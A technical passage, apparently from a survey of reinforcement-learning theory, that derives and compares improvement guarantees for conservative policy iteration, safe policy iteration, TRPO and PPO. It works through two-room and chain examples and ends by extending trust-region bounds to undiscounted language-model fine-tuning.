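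CPI also needs a greedy chooser, a procedure that takes the current policy and returns a $\pi'$ with a nearly maximal policy advantage

$$\mathbb{A}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_\mu}\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The highest policy advantage that any policy can have is $\text{OPT}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_\mu}[\max_aA^\pi(s,a)]$. Let $\xi$ be the chooser's tolerance. One round then runs as follows:

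1. The chooser returns a policy $\pi'$ with $\mathbb{A}\ge\text{OPT}-\xi$.
2. The agent runs $\pi$ from restarts to get an estimate $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ within $\xi/3$ of $\mathbb{A}$.
3. If $\hat{\mathbb{A}}<2\xi/3$, CPI stops and returns $\pi$.
4. Otherwise CPI mixes in $\pi'$ with $\alpha=(1-\gamma)^2(\hat{\mathbb{A}}-\xi/3)/(4R)$ and begins the next round.

The estimate in step 2 comes from observed rewards, so it doesn't depend on the critic that produced $\pi'$. As *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) also describes, the agent draws a state $s$ from $d^\pi_\mu$ by following $\pi$ from a restart and stopping at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. It then takes one of the $n$ actions uniformly at random, follows $\pi$ again, and adds up the discounted rewards to get a noisy estimate $q$ of $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The quantity $n\,(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s))\,q$ has expectation $\mathbb{A}$,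 apart from a small bias because the run must end.

This check prevents a poor chooser from making the policy worse, which can happen in greedy iteration. In Young and Sutton's worst-case example, API abandons the better policy, which goes right, because the critic fitted to it overvalues left. CPI would estimate the advantage of left from actual runs, find that it is about $-2$, and stop with the better policy. But a poor chooser can still end the search too early. If CPI starts from the left policy, the critic again favours left, so the chooser proposes nothing better and CPI stops there.

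### Why a small enough step helps

Let $g(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected advantage of $\pi'$ in state $s$, so that $\mathbb{A}$ is the average of $g$ over the old policy's states. Let $\varepsilon_A=\max_s|g(s)|$. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and with returns measured from $\mu$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left[\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\varepsilon_A}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right].$$

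The proof starts from the performance difference lemma. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so the expected advantage of $\pi_{\text{new}}$ in state $s$ is $\alpha g(s)$, and

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)=\alpha\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[g(s_t)].$$

The states in this sum are those the new policy visits, but the available data come from the old one. A coupling argument relates the two policies' state distributions. Two agents start in the same state and share all random outcomes. One follows $\pi$, and the other follows $\pi_{\text{new}}$ by tossing a biased coin at each step to choose between $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Until the coin first selects $\pi'$, both agents take the same actions and visit the same states.

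The probability that the coin has not selected $\pi'$ before time $t$ is $(1-\alpha)^t$. The tosses don't depend on the state, so in that case $s_t$ has exactly the distribution it has under $\pi$. With the remaining probability, $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, the new agent has already deviated and could be anywhere. Its $g(s_t)$ is then at least $-\varepsilon_A$, while the old policy's would have been at most $\varepsilon_A$. Hence

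$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[g(s_t)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s_t)]-2\varepsilon_A\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big).$$

The discounted sum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s_t)]$ is $\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$. For the deviation probabilities, two geometric series give

$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}=\frac{\alpha\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}.$$

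Substituting both sums completes the proof.

The fraction $\alpha\gamma/(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends after its first deviation. At $\gamma=0.9$, it is 2.2% for $\alpha=0.0025$, 47% for $\alpha=0.1$ and 90% for a full switch. The gain is linear in $\alpha$ because a single action from $\pi'$ in a familiar state produces it. For small $\alpha$, the penalty is quadratic because it requires two such actions, one that leads to an unfamiliar state and another taken there.

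Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar bound by tracking the state distributions directly. At each step, the total absolute difference between the two policies' state distributions grows by at most $2\alpha$, so their occupancies differ by at most $2\alpha\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For small $\alpha$, this is almost the same as the coupling bound. For a full switch at $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 18 and the coupling bound is 1.8, while the largest possible difference between two distributions is 2.

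### Choosing the step size

Nobody knows $\varepsilon_A$ without knowing the true advantages in every state. Kakade and Langford therefore replace it with its ceiling, which is $R/(1-\gamma)$ in unnormalised values. Simplifying the fraction as well, by dropping the $\gamma$ on top and using $1-\gamma$ below, leaves a quadratic:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left[\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right].$$

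This lower bound is highest at

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2\,\mathbb{A}}{4R},\qquad\text{where the guaranteed gain is}\qquad\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$ and $\mathbb{A}=1$, the step size is $0.0025$ and the guaranteed gain is $0.0125$, while returns range from 0 to 10. If $\mathbb{A}$ stayed at 1, it would take 80 rounds to guarantee an improvement of 1, and 277 rounds before the initial policy made up less than half of the mixture. The gain is quadratic in $\mathbb{A}$, so progress slows as the available advantages shrink.

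The two-room problem shows how much the small step can matter. As before, the old policy $\pi_1$ stays in the left room, and the faulty critic's greedy policy $\pi'$ crosses from either room. Crossing helps in the left room, the only one $\pi_1$ visits, so $\mathbb{A}=8$. In the right room, crossing does more harm than it does good in the left, so $\varepsilon_A=11$. With $R=2$, CPI's formula gives $\alpha=0.01$.

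| α | Gain predicted from the old policy's states | Lower bound | Actual change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.59 | 1.75 |
| 0.10 | 8.00 | −2.42 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 40.00 | −50.00 | −2.75 |
| 1.00 | 80.00 | −118.00 | −10.00 |

Although switching fully to the faulty policy loses the entire return, following it on 1% of steps raises the return from 10 to 10.66, because the agent usually crosses once and then stays in the better room for a long time. Any $\alpha$ below about 0.30 improves the return in this example, but the lower bound is positive only up to 0.063.

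In an example from Kakade's thesis, however, the bound holds with equality for every $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of ½ or move to the second state for a reward of 1. It never leaves the second state, where one action gives ½ and the other gives 0. The old policy stays in the first state and would take the ½ action in the second. The new policy moves to the second state and then takes the 0 action. Its expected advantage is $+½$ in the first state and $-½$ in the second, the highest and lowest values that $\varepsilon_A$ allows. The agent stays in the first state until it first deviates from the old policy, and is in the second state from then on.

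CPI's step size is still far too small in that example. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best mixture uses $\alpha=0.046$ and gains 0.095. The formula gives $\alpha=0.00125$ and a gain of 0.006, because it uses 10 as the bound on $\varepsilon_A$, which is actually ½. Although no smaller penalty holds for every problem with a given $\varepsilon_A$, the choice of $\alpha$ can be much improved. Kakade suggests trying several values of $\alpha$ in practice, and later work derives larger steps that keep the guarantee.

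### How many rounds it takes

When CPI continues past step 3, $\hat{\mathbb{A}}-\xi/3$ is at least $\xi/3$. It also can't exceed the true $\mathbb{A}$, because the estimate is off by at most $\xi/3$. Each update therefore raises the return from $\mu$ by at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(\xi/3)^2}{8R}=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\xi^2}{72R}.$$

The return lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so CPI stops after at most $72R^2/((1-\gamma)^2\xi^2)$ calls to the chooser, regardless of the number of states. Kakade and Langford write this limit as $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\xi$ is the tolerance in their normalised units. With $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 7,200 calls.

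Estimating $\mathbb{A}$ makes this limit 9 times larger. If the agent knew $\mathbb{A}$ exactly and stopped once $\mathbb{A}$ fell to $\xi$, the constant would be 8 instead of 72. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this version, and their draft gives the limit as $8\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ in unnormalised values, but the gain per round they state implies $8\gamma/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$.

For a fixed number of actions, estimating $\mathbb{A}$ in each round takes on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ restarts, times a logarithmic factor, and the guarantees then hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. With two actions, $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 360,000 restarts per round. The total over all rounds grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2023) lowered this to $1/\varepsilon^3$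 with a modified algorithm.

### How good the final policy is

CPI stops only if $\hat{\mathbb{A}}<2\xi/3$, which means that $\mathbb{A}<\xi$ and therefore $\text{OPT}<2\xi$. Little improvement is then available on average over the states that $\pi$ visits. An optimal policy may visit quite different states, and the performance difference lemma weights the advantages by those. With returns $J_D$ measured from the actual starting distribution,

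$$J_D(\pi^*)-J_D(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_D}\big[\max_aA^\pi(s,a)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\text{OPT}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_D(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}.$$

The second inequality reweights the states. It works because the largest advantage in a state is never negative. The occupancy $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ depends on the final policy, which nobody knows in advance, but it is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ because the starting state alone accounts for a share $1-\gamma$ of discounted time. Hence

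$$J_D(\pi^*)-J_D(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_D(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The last factor measures the mismatch between the restart distribution $\mu$ and the distribution of states that an optimal policy visits. It equals 1 if the two are identical and is infinite if $\mu$ assigns zero probability to a state that the optimal policy visits.

To see the effect of the mismatch in the two-room example, suppose the current policy $\pi_0$ stays in the left room and crosses back from the right. With restarts only on the left, $\pi_0$ never visits the right room, so $\text{OPT}=0$ and CPI stops immediately with a loss of 8. The mismatch factor is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. With restarts split equally between the rooms, $\pi_0$ spends 5% of its discounted time on the right, where staying has an advantage of 1.1, so $\text{OPT}=0.055$. The optimal policy spends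 90% of its time on the right, 18 times as much. The bound on the loss is therefore $0.055\times18/0.1=9.9$, close to the true loss of 8. A chooser with a tolerance of 0.055 or more could still miss the improvement.

Even with a perfect restart distribution, a useful guarantee can require a very large number of calls. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, the limit of 7,200 calls corresponds to $\xi=1$, which gives a bound of 200 on the loss, although no policy can lose more than 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires $\xi=0.005$, which raises the limit to 288 million calls. These are worst-case figures, but Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, also describes CPI with its original step size as very slow in practice. He considers the coverage condition rather mild, since a domain expert should be able to say roughly which states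 good policies visit.

Each round improves returns from $\mu$ but may lower returns from $D$. Kakade and Langford show that we can't generally expect both to rise, because the advantages may be large only in states that the agent rarely reaches from $D$. They suggest mixing some of $D$ into the restart distribution, which makes joint improvement possible in other cases and only slightly changes the guarantee for the final policy.

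The chooser may also have to search a restricted class of policies, such as decision trees. Agarwal and colleagues then add the gap between $\text{OPT}$ and the best policy advantage within the class to the $2\xi$ in the bound. Any efficient supervised learning method can serve as the chooser, because the class doesn't need the differentiable parameters that a policy-gradient method would require. The final policy usually lies outside the class because it is a random mixture of the initial policy and every $\pi'$ that CPI accepted, all of which the agent has to store.

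### Why an average error is enough

Suppose the chooser fits a function $f(s,a)$ to the advantages and picks the action with the highest $f$ in each state. If $e(s)$ is the largest error over the actions in state $s$, the chosen action's advantage is at most $2e(s)$ below the best action's. The policy advantage is therefore at most $2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_\mu}[e(s)]$ below $\text{OPT}$, so the chooser meets its tolerance $\xi$ if the average of $e(s)$ over visited states is at most $\xi/2$.

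A state with 0.1% of the occupancy and an error of 10 adds only 0.01 to that average. The bound for a full greedy step has to use $\varepsilon=10$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ allows a drop of 200. A full switch needs accuracy in rare states because the new policy may go to one of them and repeat its mistake there at every step. CPI can tolerate large errors in rare states because its step size $\alpha$ is tiny, which already allows for the worst possible advantage in every unfamiliar state, whatever the critic's estimate there.

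The average runs over states, but $e(s)$ is still the error for the worst action in each state. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* address this by sampling actions uniformly in the visited states. If the mean squared error on such data is $\delta$, the shortfall is at most $2\sqrt{n\delta}$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Uniform sampling would make the error visible in the earlier one-state example, because the overestimated action would make up half of the choices in the data instead of one in 10,000, and the root-mean-square error would be about 1.1 instead of 0.015.

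*A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that large errors in the visited states can stop CPI from improving the policy, but that enough runs from those states can make the estimates as accurate as needed. An implementation that skips these runs and computes $\mathbb{A}$ from the same fitted critic that chose $\pi'$ has no independent check on that choice. Eshwar and colleagues warn that CPI's guarantees often fail when function approximation makes the critic systematically wrong.

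## Larger safe steps and trust regions

CPI's mixing coefficient is tiny because its formula assumes that the greedy policy differs completely from the old one in every state and that the greedy policy's advantages are as extreme as the rewards allow. Later methods measure or limit the policy difference and the advantages, so they can guarantee that larger steps are safe.

### Measuring how far the policy moves

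The total variation between two policies in a state is

$$D(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big|.$$

It is 0 if the policies are identical there and 1 if they have no action in common. Let $\bar D$ be its average over the states that the old policy visits, weighted by $d^\pi_\mu$.

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, used this average to bound how much the occupancy distribution can change. Write $P_\pi d$ for the distribution of the next state when the current state has distribution $d$ and the agent follows $\pi$. Each policy's occupancy satisfies $d^\pi=(1-\gamma)\mu+\gamma P_\pi d^\pi$, and subtracting one such equation from the other gives

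$$d^{\pi'}-d^\pi=\gamma P_{\pi'}\big(d^{\pi'}-d^\pi\big)+\gamma\big(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi\big)d^\pi.$$

Now add up the absolute values of the entries. Applying $P_{\pi'}$ cannot increase this total. The last term compares where the two policies lead from the old policy's states, so its total is at most $2\gamma\bar D$. Hence

$$\|d^{\pi'}-d^\pi\|_1\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma\bar D}{1-\gamma}.$$

By the performance difference lemma, the change in return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $g(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$ over the new policy's states. Moving to the old policy's states changes that average by at most half of $\|d^{\pi'}-d^\pi\|_1$ times the span of $g$, which is its largest value minus its smallest. Therefore

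$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\mathbb A-\frac{\gamma\,\bar D\,\mathrm{sp}(g)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021), Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues prove this form and credit a similar derivation to a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues. Achiam's 2016 bound uses $2\varepsilon_A$, twice the largest $|g(s)|$, instead of the span. The span is never larger than $2\varepsilon_A$.

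Even a drastic change to the policy adds at most 0.01 to $\bar D$ if it is confined to states where the old policy spends 1% of its time. We can therefore estimate $\bar D$ well from sampled runs. The span is harder to estimate because it still depends on the most extreme states, including ones the agent has never seen.

### Safe policy iteration

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, introduced algorithms that choose the new policy by maximising a lower bound on the improvement and stop when they can guarantee none. Their original bound used the largest $D(s)$, and the 2021 version replaces it with the average. If the agent mixes in $\pi'$ with coefficient $\alpha$, the policy advantage, the distance and the span all shrink in proportion to $\alpha$. The gain is then linear in $\alpha$ and the penalty quadratic, so the lower bound is highest at

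$$\alpha^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb A}{2\gamma\,\bar D\,\mathrm{sp}(g)},\qquad\text{with a guaranteed gain of}\qquad\frac{\mathbb A^2}{4\gamma\,\bar D\,\mathrm{sp}(g)}.$$

Here $\bar D$ and $g$ refer to the unmixed $\pi'$. If $\alpha^*$ exceeds 1, the agent switches to $\pi'$ completely.

In the two-room example, where a faulty critic rates crossing as the best action in both rooms, $\mathbb A=8$, $\bar D=1$ and the span is $8-(-11)=19$. The formula gives a step size of $\alpha=0.023$, with a guaranteed gain of 0.94 and an actual gain of 1.21. CPI's smaller step has a guaranteed gain of 0.40 and an actual gain of 0.66.

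Safe policy iteration improves on CPI most late in a run, when the old policy already resembles the greedy one and $\bar D$ is small, because CPI's coefficient shrinks along with the available advantage. Metelli and colleagues prove that safe policy iteration reaches the optimal policy in finitely many rounds if the values are exact, the optimal policy is unique and every policy visits every state. For CPI they prove only that the loss tends to zero.

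A further version gives each state its own coefficient. It leaves the policy unchanged in states that the old policy never visits or where $\pi'$ has no positive advantage. Elsewhere it sets $\alpha(s)=\min\{1,\tau/D(s)\}$, where $\tau$ limits the total variation in any one state. States where the two policies are already close can therefore switch completely. The algorithm picks the $\tau$ that maximises

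$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\,\alpha(s)\,g(s)-\frac{2\gamma\,\tau^2\max_{s,a}Q^\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

This bound is looser than the one for a single coefficient because it uses the largest distance and the largest Q-value. In the two rooms, the algorithm doesn't change the policy in the right room, so any amount of crossing from the left would raise the return, and a full switch there would raise it from 10 to 18. But the bound is highest at $\tau=0.011$, which gains only 0.81, less than the single coefficient does.

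Metelli and colleagues also describe a version with a coefficient for each action. Within a state, it moves probability from the actions with the lowest Q-values to those with the highest. With only two actions, it is identical to the per-state version.

The experiments show the same trade-off. On a 50-state chain with exact values and $\gamma=0.9$, the single-coefficient version reached the optimal policy in 44 rounds, the per-state version took more than 100, and CPI improved very slowly. The ranking changed with sampled values. The table gives averages over ten runs on a four-state chain at $\gamma=0.5$, using the strictest accuracy setting. The totals are calculated from these averages.

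| Method | Rounds | Transitions per round | Total transitions | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 262 | 1.9 million | 507 million | 1.59 |
| Safe policy iteration, one coefficient | 16.5 | 1.9 million | 32 million | 1.60 |
| Safe policy iteration, per-state coefficients | 15 | 13.3 million | 199 million | 1.80 |

Only the per-state version reached the optimal return, but it had to estimate an advantage in every state, which isn't feasible in large problems. Even with four states, each round took millions of transitions.

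Other update rules can be faster still. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* proposes a rule that raises each action's probability in proportion to its estimated advantage, so the policy changes most where the actions differ most in value. With exact values, the rule needed fewer than 10 rounds on the 50-state chain, compared with 274 for the 2013 version of safe policy iteration. Its guarantee requires rewards that don't depend on the action, and it offers no improvement if the initial policy is deterministic. On a pendulum-balancing task, the rule found the optimal policy in two rounds with a step size far above the most conservative choice, while CPI kept the pendulum up for fewer than 15 steps even after 100 rounds.

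### The bound behind TRPO

A mixture of two neural networks is usually not a network of the same form, and storing every past network soon takes a lot of memory. Schulman and colleagues therefore extended CPI's bound to arbitrary new policies in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the algorithm TRPO.

Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest $D(s)$ over all states and $A_{\max}$ the largest $|A^\pi(s,a)|$. The proof again uses two agents that start in the same state, one following $\pi$ and the other $\pi'$. If they share random numbers, they can choose different actions in the same state $s$ with probability exactly $D(s)$. The probability that they have chosen different actions before time $t$ is therefore at most $1-(1-D_{\max})^t$.

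For CPI, this probability multiplied the largest advantage of the greedy policy. Here there is a second reason for the penalty to be small. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so $g(s)=\sum_a(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s))A^\pi(s,a)$, and $|g(s)|\le2D_{\max}A_{\max}$. At time $t$, the average of $g$ over the new agent's states is thus at most $4D_{\max}A_{\max}(1-(1-D_{\max})^t)$ below its average over the old agent's states. The discounted sum is the same one as in CPI's proof:

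$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}D_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-D_{\max}))}\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}D_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi'(a\mid s))]$, is often easier to handle in practice. By Pinsker's inequality, $D(s)^2$ is at most half the KL divergence, so the penalty becomes $2\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest KL divergence over all states. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) gives the penalty in this form.

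Choosing the policy that maximises this lower bound cannot reduce the return, because keeping the old policy makes the bound zero. This argument requires exact advantages and a search that finds a policy whose bound is at least zero, but the new policy doesn't have to be a mixture.

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, extend the idea to plain policy gradients. For common policy classes, the return is smooth in the policy's parameters, so a gradient step again has a linear gain and a quadratic penalty. Because the gradient is estimated from sampled runs, they choose the step size and the number of runs together so that each update improves the policy with high probability.

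### The permitted step at γ = 0.99

Suppose the old policy always takes an action with advantage zero, while another action in each state has advantage $A_{\max}$. Shifting a share $D$ of the probability to the better action in every state gives $\mathbb A=DA_{\max}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the simplified TRPO bound then guarantees a change in return of

$$A_{\max}\,(100D-39{,}600D^2).$$

This is highest at $D=(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)=0.00126$. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) also derives this radius from the bound. At this radius, the new policy may depart from the old one about once in 800 steps. The table gives the guaranteed changes in units of $A_{\max}$.

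| Total variation in every state | KL limit that ensures it | Guaranteed change, simplified bound | Guaranteed change, full fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00126 | 0.0000032 | +0.063 | +0.070 |
| 0.002 | 0.000008 | +0.042 | +0.068 |
| 0.005 | 0.00005 | −0.49 | −0.16 |
| 0.071 | 0.01 | −191 | −17.7 |

A KL limit of 0.01 is about 3,100 times the limit that maximises the simplified guarantee. Keeping the full fraction raises the bound considerably for large steps, but not above zero.

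The average-divergence bound gives a guarantee for TRPO's actual constraint, which limits the average KL divergence to a radius $\delta$. The old policy satisfies the constraint and has a policy advantage of zero, so the best policy within the radius has $\mathbb A\ge0$. Only the penalty remains, and by Pinsker's inequality Achiam gets

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

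At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the guarantee allows a loss of up to $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_A$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only if $\varepsilon_A$ is below 0.071. Limiting the loss to 1 when $\varepsilon_A=0.1$ would require a radius $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-7}$.

Using the average bound as a training objective can prevent any policy improvement. Achiam's algorithm replaces $\varepsilon_A$, which depends on the new policy, with the constant $A_{\max}$. Moving a share $D(s)$ of the probability can gain at most $2A_{\max}D(s)$, but the penalty is $2\gamma A_{\max}D(s)/(1-\gamma)$. For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, the penalty is larger than the gain, so the algorithm never changes the policy if it uses the true $A_{\max}$. Achiam warns that a worst-case coefficient may be too conservative, and that a smaller heuristic one may let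 performance fall.

### What TRPO and PPO leave out

TRPO maximises an estimate of $\mathbb A$ subject to the average KL limit. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint to allow larger updates reliably. Users tune the radius $\delta$, which no longer follows from $\gamma$ and $A_{\max}$. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) instead adjusts the radius during training by comparing the actual improvement with the predicted one, as classical trust-region optimisation does.

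Averaging the divergence over visited states also removes the limit on how much the policy can change in any single state. A policy can change completely in a state with 0.1% of the occupancy while adding only 0.001 to $\bar D$. The average-divergence bound accounts for this change only through $\varepsilon_A$, which grows if the change is bad.

Both algorithms also use estimated advantages, and a trust region reduces the damage from errors in those estimates but doesn't detect them. If the estimates in state $s$ are off by up to $c(s)$, Achiam shows that the average bound still holds with an extra penalty of $2c(s)D(s)$ in that state. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL radius of 0.01, an error of 1 in every state can therefore lower the return by up to 14, compared with 200 for a complete switch.

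Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the explicit constraint as well. Let $w=\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average over sampled actions of

$$\min\big(w\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,\hat A\big),$$

where clipping replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and $\kappa$ is often 0.2. Once an action with a positive estimated advantage becomes 20% more likely, raising its probability further earns nothing.

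Total variation is half the average of $|w-1|$ over the old policy's actions. If every ratio stayed within 0.2 of 1, $D(s)$ would be at most 0.1, which is about 80 times the radius of 0.00126. But clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay in this range, because it only removes any gain in the objective from moving them further, and updates for other states can still move them through shared parameters.

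A small example shows how large this effect can be. A policy chooses between two actions, and the log-odds of the first action are $\theta$ in state X and $0.1\theta$ in state Y. The first action has the higher advantage in both states, and $\theta$ starts at 0. The ratio of the first action's new probability to its old one reaches 1.2 in X at $\theta=0.41$, where the objective for X becomes flat. The objective for Y keeps rising until $\theta=4.05$. At that point the probability of the first action is 0.6 in Y but 0.98 in X, and the total variation between the old and new policies in X is 0.48.

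Several studies looked for these gaps in practice. Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, showed that PPO neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a well-defined trust region, and proposed a modified objective that pushes ratios back once they go too far. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, attributed most of PPO's reward gain over TRPO to implementation details outside the core algorithm. PPO's success is therefore weak evidence for the improvement bound it derives from.

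More recently, Li and colleagues made the link between clipping and the constraint precise. Under standard assumptions about the function class, their clipped objective gives the same update as a sample-based version of TRPO with a total-variation limit. Each action's clipping range is the state's total budget minus the amount that the other sampled actions there have already used. PPO instead gives each action a fixed range that doesn't depend on the other actions. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the bound, starting from the same limit on the largest total variation.

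### Mixing in deep Q-learning

Researchers were slow to apply CPI's explicit mixture to deep networks. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) calls CPI algorithms notoriously difficult to implement, partly because they need a fresh estimate of the current policy's Q-function before every update. Its method builds a target policy from critics that learn from older data, then moves the actor towards that policy with a fixed coefficient of 0.01. At $\gamma=0.99$, with $R=1$ and a policy advantage of 1, CPI's formula would allow a coefficient of only 0.000025.

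Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019) combined CPI with deep Q-learning for problems with discrete actions in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* (Deep CPI). One network learns Q-values from the label $r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\hat Q(s',a')$, which averages over the current policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. A second network learns to imitate the mixture of the current policy and the greedy one, so the agent doesn't have to store its earlier policies. With $\alpha=1$, the second network imitates the greedy policy, and the method is close to DQN.

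"Deep Conservative Policy Iteration" reports extensive tests of Deep CPI on CartPole, a simple balancing task, and further tests on a subset of Atari games. The paper concludes that revisiting classic algorithms such as CPI may make deep reinforcement learning better and more stable. Deep CPI doesn't inherit CPI's guarantee, because its second network only approximates the mixture and it doesn't use fresh runs to check the greedy policy's advantage.

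Deep CPI can also adapt its mixing coefficient during training, using a rule inspired by the theory. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) tests a related adaptive coefficient on five Atari games, in a method that also penalises KL divergence from the previous policy. It reports that this method balances learning speed and oscillation better than the methods it was compared with, including a version with the coefficient fixed at 1.

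Fixed coefficients can still do well on small problems. Metelli and colleagues ran several methods on Koller and Parr's four-state problem with a linear critic. API oscillated again, but both versions of safe policy iteration reached the optimal policy. CPI with a fixed coefficient of 0.5 also reached it, very quickly and without oscillating. On a noisy grid with four actions, a fixed coefficient of 0.05 soon gave good returns, but they settled slightly below those of the version with a separate coefficient for each action. That version used about 260,000 transitions per round, while standard CPI used 10,000.

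The best fixed values in these two problems differ by a factor of ten. Metelli and colleagues found them by trying four candidates on each problem. An adaptive rule avoids that search, which matters most when every trial is expensive or risky.

The coefficient can also follow a schedule set in advance. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses CPI with a coefficient proportional to $1/k$ in round $k$. It assumes that whenever a policy is far from the best one, some policy in the class gives a correspondingly large first-order improvement. The number of rounds needed to reach a policy loss of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when each step maximises the guaranteed gain.

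## Trust-region bounds over thousands of tokens

PPO and its variants are a standard way to fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning. In each episode, the model takes a prompt and generates a response of $T$ tokens, each a word or part of a word, and $T$ can be in the thousands. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary. The reward $R$ usually comes only at the end, for instance 1 if a program accepts the final answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise.

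Discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ would shrink the reward for a correct answer that ends at the 4,096th token to about $10^{-18}$ at the first token. Training therefore uses $\gamma=1$, so $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a response.

### Bounds without a discount factor

The penalty in the discounted TRPO bound is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is undefined at $\gamma=1$. The radius derived from the bound, a total variation of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, is zero at that point. In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues prove that the formal trust region then contains only the old policy. They conclude that users should tune the radius instead of deriving it from the bound. As evidence that a positive radius can work, they cite GSPO, which clips one average ratio per response. GSPO trains stably at its usual setting, which corresponds to an average total variation of about 0.014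 per token.

The theorem concerns the discounted formula. A response has finitely many tokens, so a finite bound does exist. Let $\pi$ be the old policy, which wrote the sampled responses, and $\pi'$ the new one. A token's advantage is the amount by which it changes the expected reward if $\pi$ writes the rest. Let $g_t(s)$ be the average advantage of the new policy's token at position $t$. The performance difference lemma becomes a plain sum, and the predicted gain $L$ is the same sum over the old policy's states:

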